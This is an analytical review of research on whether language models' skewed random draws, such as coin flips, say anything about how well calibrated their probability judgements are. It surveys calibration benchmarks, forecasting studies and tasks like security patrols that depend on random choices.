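The expected error is lowest when the credence c equals the probability p. With p at 50.25%, the expected error is 0.25 for a credence of 50.25% and 0.49 for a credence of 99.7%.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the critic some support, because they define a model's credences entirely by its token probabilities. To find its credence in a claim p, they consider how it would continue after the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and call the total as(p). The total for all the ways to disagree is ds(p). The credence is then

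cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model agrees with probability 0.60, disagrees with probability 0.20 and otherwise changes the subject, its credence is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

However, this definition doesn't make the 99.7% a credence. Lovering and colleagues got that number from an unfinished sentence about a character called Tommy, and they didn't ask whether Tommy's marble was red. If they had asked and GPT-4o had put 99.7% on "yes", its credence would have been badly wrong. The two probabilities might be similar, but somebody would have to check.

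Hofweber and colleagues also give a reason to treat the two cases differently. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas a person who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't making a mistake. Tommy and the marble exist only in the prompt, so a model that completes the sentence seems closer to imagining the marble's colour than to having a belief about it. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs at all, because developers train these models only to match text. Training that rewards truthful answers could give a model beliefs, so GPT-4o is a better candidate than a base model.

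Even if the 99.7% were a credence, it wouldn't break the rules they defend. Those are rules of coherence, which require a model's credences to fit together. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain breaks them, and would do better to give 50% to each. The two squared errors would then add up to 0.50 instead of 0.52, whether or not it rains. A model that gives 99.7% to red and 0.3% to blue is coherent, because the two add up to 100%. To fault it, the critic also needs the rule that credences should match known chances. Most people would accept that rule, but it applies to beliefs, so the critic still has to show that the 99.7% is a belief.

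In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) reject the formula itself. They point out that "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to a claim, so it is arbitrary to count only agreement and disagreement. Suppose a model answers "unlikely" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.05 and "no" with 0.05. The formula gives it a credence of 50%, though "unlikely" is by far its most probable answer. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out on purpose, to keep the strength of a belief separate from the model's comments on it, but the result in this example is still odd. A model's probabilities can also change when someone rephrases the question, and Keeling and Street see no clear way to decide which wording reveals its credence.

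Keeling and Street also doubt the other common measures. A stated probability is itself drawn at random, so the model might have stated a different one. The share of repeated answers that agree depends on the temperature, which the user chooses, and it would be strange to say that raising the temperature makes a model less sure about coins. They think that a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded from the draw, would avoid this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies of a model's answers match its credences.

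These doubts help those who defend coin-flip tests, but they also threaten the first premise. If nobody can measure a model's credences, nobody can compare them with the truth. The best solution is to restate the premise without credences, so that calibration is a relation between the truth and the signals that people use as probability judgements. Keeling and Street describe this approach, although they don't think it is what most researchers mean. If answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time, a user can rely on the mark whether or not the model believes anything.

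This is a problem for the defender, because a programmer might write software that uses the token probability of "red", 99.7%, as a forecast of the marble's colour. That forecast would be badly calibrated, which would be a real problem for the software's users, though not for somebody who asks the model for the chance of red and reads its written answer.

### Choosing questions that flatter

If calibration depends on the questions, a developer can choose questions that make a model look well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 1,000 claims and only 600 are true, so it is overconfident. If the developer drops 250 of the false claims without disclosing it, 600 of the remaining 750 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, and the developer can advertise perfect calibration.

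Some sets make a model look better than it is, even without any such cheating. *Are language models good at making predictions?* points out that someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on flips of a fair coin, even though they can't predict how the coin will land.

The reply is that testers can follow rules when they choose a set. Whoever builds the set W, or the developer's flattering one, has to know which claims are false before deciding which to keep. A tester who draws 100 claims at random from the model's 1,000 can't select them that way, and will usually find between 50 and 70 true ones, which is enough to reveal the overconfidence. The tester can also report a Brier score to expose the person who always says 50%.

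Random selection doesn't settle which collection to draw from. GPT-4 would surely have done better if *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* had paired New York with small towns. Neither collection is the correct one. The 52.9% describes GPT-4 on cities of similar rank, and even there it is imprecise, since the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 35.2% to 70.5%.

The second premise doesn't exclude coins either. "Models are badly calibrated on requests for random draws" is a claim about a particular set of questions, as the premise requires. The premise only stops people from extending that claim to medical questions or trivia without more evidence. To exclude coins altogether, a defender needs a reason to prefer some sets of questions to others, and intended use is supposed to be that reason.

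### Intended use, misuse and unfamiliar input

The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use that a provider intends for its system, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, which fits the third premise well.

The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that depart from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A provider can therefore foresee a use it did not intend.

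Both terms differ from "out-of-distribution input", a machine-learning term for input unlike a model's training data. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on that data and not on anyone's plans, as these examples show.

| Request to a general assistant | Intended? | Foreseeable? | Similar to the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translate a rarely written language, as advertised | Yes | Yes | No |
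| Screen job applications, which the provider forbids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast earthquakes from unlabelled sensor readings | No | Hardly | No |
| Flip a coin | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

People write about flipping coins all the time, so a defender can't excuse the skew by saying that the request is out of distribution. It is harder to say whether flipping coins is an intended use, since providers rarely promise or forbid it.

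The job applications come from CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, which describes a hypothetical case where Microsoft forbids customers to screen applicants with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a customer's company does it anyway. The article treats this as fundamentally changing the system's intended purpose for that company. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk is treated as its provider, and one lawyer in the article warns that companies could do this without realising it. The original provider's documents therefore don't always determine a tool's intended purpose.

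### Misusing a model or misusing a score

The argument is more convincing if the misuse lies in what researchers conclude from a chatbot's answers, since it sounds odd to say that a person who types "flip a coin" is misusing it. Educational testing has a well-developed account of how people draw the wrong conclusions from test answers.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint rulebook from three American organisations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a particular reading of test scores for a particular use (quoted in Shepard, 2016). On this definition, a test can't be called valid in general, just as a model can't be called calibrated in general. Evidence that a maths test is good for placing students in the right course doesn't show that it is also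 good for evaluating their teachers, so anyone who proposes the new use has to supply new evidence.

Some testing theorists object that this definition mixes up what a score means with what people should do with it. Shepard defends it as a single idea, because people design tests for particular uses and have to check that the tests are adequate for them. A thousand independent calls are a good measure of how often a model answers "heads". On either view, a researcher who wants to use that result to decide how far to trust the model's medical answers needs separate evidence, because that is a new interpretation and a new use.

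### An assistant with no short list of uses

The third premise is most convincing for a narrow tool. If a hospital buys a model only to turn doctors' notes into billing codes, its coin flips are irrelevant. A chatbot's intended use is much harder to define. The European Commission's text describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve "a variety of purposes", built on a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Making a random choice could easily be one of those tasks. If intended use includes normal use, people who ask chatbots to flip coins help make coin flipping an intended use.

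The best reply is that nobody needs a list. A tester could take a random sample of the requests that people actually send, so that each kind of request counts as much as it occurs. Suppose 2% of requests ask for random draws, and suppose, as the scope version allows, that these can be scored for calibration. If the average gap is 0.35 on the draws and 0.05 on everything else, the overall gap is

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.056

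Replying that the coin barely changes the result gives up part of the conclusion. A small effect on the score is still an effect, so the coin is then weak evidence of miscalibration instead of no evidence.

Weighting requests by how often they occur would also give little weight to questions about accidental poisoning, which may be as rare as requests for coin flips. No sensible tester would neglect those questions. Once testers give more weight to requests where mistakes do more harm, the weight of random draws depends on what people use them for. A flip that assigns a patient to a treatment matters far more than one that decides who washes up. The scope version of the argument therefore works for a billing tool, but it doesn't justify leaving coin flips out of the test of a general assistant.

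### When the user asks for a draw

A user who asks for a fair coin flip has given a clear instruction, and a model that nearly always answers "heads" isn't following it. Lovering and colleagues hold more generally that when a text has several possible continuations, the model's probabilities should be proportional to those the text implies. They contrast "the weighted coin flip was", which has several, with "the Eiffel Tower is in", which has only one right continuation.

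To support the rule, Lovering and colleagues point out that other researchers expect a model's explanation of an answer to capture why the model gave it. They think there should be a similar expectation for the model's probabilities. They add that faithful matching isn't always desirable, and they exclude exaggeration and other non-literal language from the rule.

A defender of the judgement version can accept all of this. If a user asks for an answer in French and the model replies in English, it has failed to do what the user wanted, but nobody concludes that it is overconfident. Skewed coin flips are the same kind of failure. No single "heads" is a mistake, because the fault appears only in the frequencies. Researchers also need many answers to measure confidence calibration, but each of those answers is true or false by itself.

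An answer to a coin-flip request can be false only if it reports a flip that never happened, as when a model without any tools writes "I flipped a coin and it landed heads". Producing heads and tails more evenly wouldn't help, since "it landed tails" would be equally untrue.

The rule is therefore a standard for sampling fidelity, and whether it is a good one depends on how people use the output. Lovering and colleagues say that correctly calibrated models are critical in medicine, citing radiology as an example. If a shadow on a scan has a 20% chance of being cancer, a model that gives "cancer" a probability of 20% would help software that reads token probabilities. It would not help a patient who receives one sampled answer, because one in five such patients would hear "cancer" by chance, when each of them needs to hear that the risk is 20%.

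Their more worrying evidence is that details with no bearing on which marble is drawn affect the probabilities. Besides the names and order of the colours, they examined how common the numbers in a problem are in ordinary text, using a public collection of 3 trillion tokens in place of the models' own training data. For base models, the marble probabilities tended to be further off when one number was much more common than the other (correlations between 0.55 and 0.71). For the four GPT models the relationship was reversed (−0.40 to −0.61). Lovering and colleagues conclude that people should hesitate to let models make probabilistic choices in more complicated situations, and that seems right. To extend the warning to probability judgements, someone would have to show that the same details also sway the probabilities a model states.

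Under the judgement version of the argument, mistakes about chance still count as errors. In another test from *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, GPT-4 saw a series of marbles from a bag that was either two-thirds red or two-thirds green, and had to estimate the probability that the bag was mostly red. After ten marbles of each colour, the right answer is 50%, whatever the order. GPT-4 gave 61.5% when the early marbles were mostly red and 35% when they were mostly green, and both are wrong probability judgements. But in the same essay's coin-flip test, GPT-4 only produced sequences. Showing that it believed heads was due would have required asking for the chance of heads after a run of tails and getting an answer above 50%.

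### From "not a judgement" to "no evidence"

If a draw isn't a judgement, a skewed draw can't itself be miscalibration. It could still be evidence of miscalibration if the two tend to occur together, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection.

Post-training could plausibly cause both skewed coin flips and overconfidence. It can push the probability of "heads" towards 100%, and it can do the same to the model's favourite answer to a factual question. If it also made models state too much confidence in those answers, the models with the most skewed coin flips would tend to be the most overconfident, and a coin-flip test would be a quick way to flag them.

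The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the skew of a model's draws reveals little about how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Definitions of calibration or misuse cannot establish this, so researchers have to test both the draws and the probability judgements of the same models and see whether models that do badly on one also do badly on the other.

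## Whether probability judgements hold up where draws fail

If the misuse argument is right, a model can be bad at drawing from a distribution but good at judging probabilities. Researchers have tested such judgements by asking models to state the chances in a situation the prompt describes, to predict a coin after seeing some of its flips, and to say how confident they are in factual answers. Models do well when the prompt more or less contains the probabilities, and sometimes very badly when they have to judge whether they can do something new. Between these extremes, results depend on the model and on how researchers measure its confidence.

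### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and tried ten kinds of prompt on each. In eight of them, they asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target. In the other two, they asked the model to set out the whole distribution in a single response.

| Prompt | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
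| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Warning about the model's bias | 0.52 |
| Worked examples | 0.50 |
| A sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| List of examples in one response | 0.03 |
| Probabilities in one response | 0.03 |

The three single-draw prompts not shown in the table scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The sampling algorithm didn't help much because it needs a random number, which the model also had to make up. GPT-4o did take the stated probabilities into account. When the target changed from 70% A to 70% B, it went from answering A nearly every time to answering B nearly every time.

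The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks because the prompt contained the target, so writing "A: 0.70, B: 0.30" takes little more than copying. Listing examples is also partly a sampling task, but it is easier than sampling in independent calls because the model can see its earlier examples and balance the totals.

A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion polls, without giving the answers in the prompt. When GPT-4o estimated how the public had responded, its estimates were on average 0.22 away from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as one simulated respondent at a time. The estimates were clearly better, but a distance of 0.22 still means that about a fifth of the respondents would have to change their answers to match them. Three open models showed a smaller advantage on other poll questions, with distances of 0.18 to 0.20 for estimates and 0.25 to 0.36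 for simulated respondents.

Models that correctly answer questions about probability can still get the probabilities wrong when they complete a text. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues tested ten open models, chosen to represent the state of the art in late 2025, on about 1,300 scenarios. They turned each scenario into a multiple-choice question about a probability and an unfinished text whose next word would be the outcome. One scenario concerned Sam, a hospital worker, and gave rates of illness among staff, 18% of whom worked in surgical wards.

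| Condition | Surgical wards | Elsewhere | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

The prompt left out the last column, which is the average of the other two weighted by the number of staff. For anxiety, it is 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10%. When asked for the chance that Sam had anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then had it continue a reply that began, "I conclude that Sam is most likely to suffer from". The model gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%, although burnout is more likely. In the explanation that followed, it calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that Sam most likely had anxiety.

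The sentence is a false claim about which condition is most likely, so a defender of the misuse argument can't dismiss it as a bad draw. A model that always gave its best guess would have written "burnout".

The same problem appeared in simpler scenarios. When the prompt partly revealed the result of a die roll, for example by stating that it was greater than 3, the models often gave the highest probability to an outcome that wasn't the most likely one. They did this even though they could usually answer the equivalent multiple-choice question correctly. Mentioning an earlier, unrelated set of coin flips also made their completions less accurate, but most models' multiple-choice answers stayed accurate.

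Some of the other results concern only draws. The ten models gave the option labelled "A" a probability between 0.72 and 0.99 when told that two options were equally likely. Neither option is a better guess, so this is poor sampling fidelity, not a false claim. The failure isn't universal. Llama 3.3 70B was close to even across the six faces of a fair die, as long as the prompt didn't mention an earlier roll.

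These models often stated a probability and then failed to use it in the next sentence. This supports separating drawing from judging, but it also means that a model that answers a direct question correctly may not use that answer elsewhere.

### Predicting a coin from its flips

A model can also learn a coin's bias from its results. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, and a coin has given h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

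(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every possible bias is equally likely at first. After seven heads in ten flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 8/12, or about 67%. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* first gave small open models prompts that stated the coin's bias, such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The stated figure had little effect on the base models, which gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. The post-trained versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%.

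Showing the models actual flips worked better. As few as three flips brought their probabilities much closer to the coin's bias, but even 100 didn't close the gap completely. The researchers concluded that the models mostly start from a bad estimate and then update it reasonably well.

To look at the updating itself, they showed models 100 flips of a coin that changed halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%. The models' probabilities followed the change faster than the formula above would. In some cases, a version that gradually forgets old flips fitted them almost perfectly. It keeps one count for heads, α, and one for tails, β, and shrinks both before adding each new result:

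α ← γα + (1 if heads), β ← γβ + (1 if tails), probability of heads = α / (α + β)

With γ = 1, every flip counts equally. With γ = 0.9, a value chosen here for illustration, the two counts never add up to more than 10, so the estimate depends mainly on the last ten or twenty flips. By the end of the experiment it would be about 25%, which is right for the changed coin, compared with about 50% for γ = 1. But forgetting makes the estimate less accurate if the coin never changes. For a steady coin with 75% heads, the typical error with γ = 0.9 would be about 10 percentage points, however many flips there were. With γ = 1, it would fall to about 4 points after 100 flips.

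*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared their predictions with the formula's. All the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models' often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

It is unclear whether the larger models misjudged the coin. The prompt asked them to "Predict the next flip", and the researchers took the token probability of heads as the model's estimate of the bias. But the best prediction for a coin with 75% heads is heads every time, so a model that judged the bias correctly could still put nearly all its probability on heads. Asking for the chance of heads as a number would distinguish a wrong estimate of the bias from a correct estimate followed by the best prediction.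 The number might still be wrong, as GPT-4's stated probabilities were for the bag of red and green marbles.

### Confidence in factual answers

Factual questions are closer to what people normally ask chatbots. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected the model's calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat it as a rare example of a developer publishing such results. They report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues partly remedied this by asking post-trained models to state their confidence. These stated probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

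Developers have since published less about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to choose one of four answers and state the probability that it was right. Someone who guesses at random and honestly gives 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.188. Lower scores are better.

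| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses at 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesses. Flash-Lite would have improved its score by stating 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Newer models have since replaced those at the top of this table, but the results show that stated confidence can be good in one model and very bad in another released at about the same time.

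The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so equal scores don't mean equally good calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. It scored 0.103, which means its confidence tended to be higher when it was right. The volunteer answered only about 70% correctly and would have scored above 0.20 with a constant confidence, so the volunteer's 0.105 is a larger improvement. But this was only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

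Results on exam questions are more favourable. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) asked models to answer questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and rate their own uncertainty. More than 90% of the answers with the lowest uncertainty ratings were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as the ratings rose. A student could reasonably use these ratings to decide which answers to check.

The results were worse in a trivia competition. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports 93 matches involving 17 human teams and three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. Human teams played models in 55 matches and each other in the rest. Each question was a series of clues that became easier, and teams could interrupt to answer, so doing well depended on judging when they knew enough. On a question whose answer was Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues" and lost five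 points, while the human team waited and won ten. The models were more accurate overall, but people were generally better calibrated. The models were more overconfident than people when wrong and relatively underconfident when right.

Writers for this competition had revised the questions until GPT-3.5 could answer them only near the end, so they resemble the specially chosen claims that make a forecaster look bad. The researchers also used older questions, which nobody had designed to fool models, to set the confidence threshold at which each model would interrupt. Some early interruptions may therefore reflect a threshold too low for this competition. The results are good evidence of overconfidence on hard clues, but weaker evidence about ordinary questions.

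Models also show confidence by answering when they could decline. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance or declines instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither result measures calibration, since a model can answer every question and still give each answer an accurate probability. But a user who sees only the answers gets no warning about the wrong ones.

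The usual scoring rules encourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues, argue that training and testing under such rules rewards confident guessing. Like the incentive behind skewed coins, this one favours giving the single most promising answer.

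A model can state its confidence poorly even when it has computed a good estimate of whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the numbers that models compute internally that gave a well-calibrated estimate of this. A different pattern determined the confidence that the model stated, and the two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Reading the first pattern and adjusting the second to match it greatly reduced the calibration error.

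### Unfamiliar subjects

Questions unlike a model's training data still have true and false answers, so the misuse argument doesn't apply to them as it does to coin flips, at least under the judgement version.

A lack of knowledge doesn't by itself make models overconfident. ConfidenceBench includes questions that almost nobody could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The best models' confidence on these questions was about 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. They were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident.

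Models do worse when an unfamiliar question looks answerable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models judge authors' ages from their writing and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 was only slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12 between confidence and correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between the two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

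Each model tended to state roughly the same confidence whatever the question. Average confidence ranged from 62 for one model to 88 for another, so the number was more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was right. A model's stated confidence could still match its overall accuracy, but it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

The clearest failure comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also gave a probability for each. Models from the same family then tried to settle them. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty, which left 87.

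| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The stated chances implied that it would solve about 54 problems, and it solved nine. Solving nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, but the probabilities were very poor forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09.

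The model's overconfidence can't be explained by the fact that it chose its own problems and kept only those to which it gave at least 50%. Any forecaster looks overconfident if its claims are selected for being false, but these problems were selected by the model's own probabilities. If those probabilities were calibrated, about 60% of the problems marked 60% would be solved, even if nobody looked at the ones marked 20%. A better explanation is that the researchers asked for 100 problems with at least even odds. If the model could find only 20, it may have raised its estimates for the others to complete the list.

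The stated probabilities were unreliable as percentages, but their ranking could still help a mathematician decide which problems to try first. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

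### When confidence is itself a count of draws

Some measures of confidence rely on repeated draws, as a coin-flip test does. Semantic confidence, for instance, is based on how many of a model's repeated answers agree in meaning, so the collapse that distorts coin flips could distort it too. This is a serious objection to the misuse argument, which treats measuring confidence and flipping coins as separate.

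An invented example shows how one change can damage both. Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of question with its favourite answer 70% of the time and with two others 20% and 10% of the time, and the favourite is right for 70% of such questions. Its semantic confidence is well calibrated. Now suppose that further training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The favourite gets

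0.7² / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.49 / 0.54 = 91%

The most likely answer is the same, so it is still right 70% of the time, but the semantic confidence is now 21 points too high. The same operation would raise a coin's probability of heads from 60% to 69%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested whether real models lose this kind of calibration. The researchers compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, including trivia and mathematics. The models answered in a single word, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

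So the objection is right about semantic confidence. Post-training tends to damage both a model's draws and the calibration of its repeated answers. But collapse can't fully explain this, because base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering, as the researchers' theory predicted.

Token probabilities have a similar problem. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), models answering scientific questions put almost all their probability on a single first token. The gaps between the logits were so large that changing the temperature couldn't restore a useful measure of confidence. The paper found semantic confidence more dependable on long scientific answers, so the damage to it probably varies with the kind of question.

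Stating a probability avoids the most direct form of the problem, because the probability can be read from a single answer instead of counted over many. If 70% is right, a model that writes "70%" in every call is better than one whose answer varies. GPT-4o can therefore describe a 70/30 distribution almost perfectly while drawing A every time.

But models also write these percentages one token at a time, and they may overuse certain percentages just as they overuse certain numbers. That would fit the results on authors' ages, where each model's confidence stayed close to its own usual level. It would also fit Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose stated confidence on ConfidenceBench was nearly always close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. This is only a guess, since a model could also repeat a number because it can't tell easy questions from hard ones.

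The misuse argument depends on which measure of confidence someone uses. A program that measures confidence by how often the model's repeated answers agree may fail for much the same reason as the model's coin flips. If a person instead asks the model how sure it is, the number it gives may or may not be reliable, and the coin flips are much weaker evidence about that.

### People and the missing comparison

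Human performance suggests that drawing at random and judging probabilities may be separate abilities. When people try to choose at random, they favour 7 and heads, and they switch between heads and tails too often. Yet some people are very good at judging probabilities. The standard example is weather forecasters, who get unusually good practice because they soon find out whether it rained.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects Brier scores for people and language models from ForecastBench, which asks about real future events. In 2024, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 by itself and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) mentions a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Leading models were consistently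 overconfident in that test, and most did worse than they would have by always giving the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general.

More recent models have also struggled to beat the betting market. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast all 104 matches, which took place after the models' training data ended. None had a better Brier score than the market. The market is a high standard because its odds combine the knowledge of many people with money at stake. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would score worse than the market if it had less information.

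The passersby who chose 7 and the forecasters who predicted rain were different people, so these studies don't show good forecasting and poor randomising in the same individuals, although practice at forecasting probably doesn't remove a preference for 7. A language model produces both its coin flips and its stated probabilities by predicting the next token, and post-training changes both. The human evidence therefore shows that people can judge probabilities well without randomising well, but it doesn't show how closely the two abilities are connected in a model.

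None of the studies above correlates the two abilities across many models. The nearest evidence is Jang and colleagues' comparison across the 100 opinion questions, where the error in GPT-4o's description of a question's results had almost no correlation (0.008) with the error in its simulated answers. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were more accurate than its simulated answers, with an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. These results cover only one model, so they don't show whether models with worse draws also have worse judgement.

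If someone compared many models, the result would probably depend on which ones they included. Base models tend to do better than post-trained models at both drawing and semantic calibration, so a mixture of the two would probably show a correlation. Coin flips are less useful for identifying which post-trained models judge probabilities well, because nearly all of them draw badly, while the Brier scores of their stated confidence on ConfidenceBench range from 0.103 to 0.367. How badly each model draws might still be informative.

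An experiment could go further by training one ability and measuring the other. Baldelli and colleagues have already trained 12 models to draw numbers from known distributions, which typically cut the models' error by between a half and three quarters, even on kinds of distribution the models hadn't been trained on. They then tested the models on variety, general knowledge, arithmetic and predicting ordinary text, and found that arithmetic sometimes got worse. Their main tests didn't include confidence in factual answers. Recording a model's stated confidence on the same factual questions before and after this training would show whether learning to draw numbers accurately also improves its calibration.

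## Tasks that need random draws

The misuse argument is weakest where people build systems that depend on a language model's random choices. A security patrol that keeps checking the same place is easy to avoid, and a simulated survey is misleading if nearly everyone in it gives the same answer. Drawing at random is part of the intended use in these tasks, so the scope version of the argument doesn't apply. The judgement version still holds, because a model can choose patrol locations badly without giving a wrong probability for anything.

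### A patrol that an attacker can predict

Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol for four servers, A, B, C and D, and to choose one to inspect on each call. They instructed the models to give each server an equal chance, so that an attacker who adapts to the patrol couldn't exploit it. They made 1,024 independent calls.

In this scenario, the attacker watches the patrol for a while and then attacks one server. The attack fails if the patrol is inspecting that server and succeeds otherwise. If the patrol inspects server i with probability pᵢ, an attack on it succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The attacker does best by choosing the server that the patrol inspects least, so the success rate is

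1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four shares add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/4, and the attacker's success rate can't be below 75%. Only equal shares keep it at 75%. A patrol that inspected the servers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would let 90% of attacks through.

The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fair patrol stops one attack in four, but Gemini 3 Flash would stop about one in 30 and the other two models about one in 1,000. Gu and colleagues note that strong models can work out that equal random inspection is the best strategy, but then don't follow it.

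These rates assume that the attacker knows the patrol's habits. This is realistic because a model's most common answers are stable, and an attacker who knew the prompt could send it to the same model repeatedly and count the replies.

Inspecting each server equally often wouldn't be enough to protect them. A patrol that repeatedly went through servers A, B, C and D in order would inspect each a quarter of the time, but an attacker who noticed the order would never be caught. Letting a model see its earlier choices is therefore a poor remedy, even though it evens out the totals. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 random digits in one response, some of the lists repeated the same pattern every ten digits.

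### Exam answers and coat colours

Gu and colleagues also asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and give the correct answer. The models made C the correct answer far too often. As the researchers describe it, they didn't specify where the correct answer should go. The request was therefore underspecified, since a teacher who needs one question has no reason to mind if the answer is C.

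Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical questions each, in independent calls, and to place the correct answer randomly and uniformly among A, B, C and D. All six were clearly skewed, though not in the same direction. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D, so a student could score almost 47% on its questions by always answering B.

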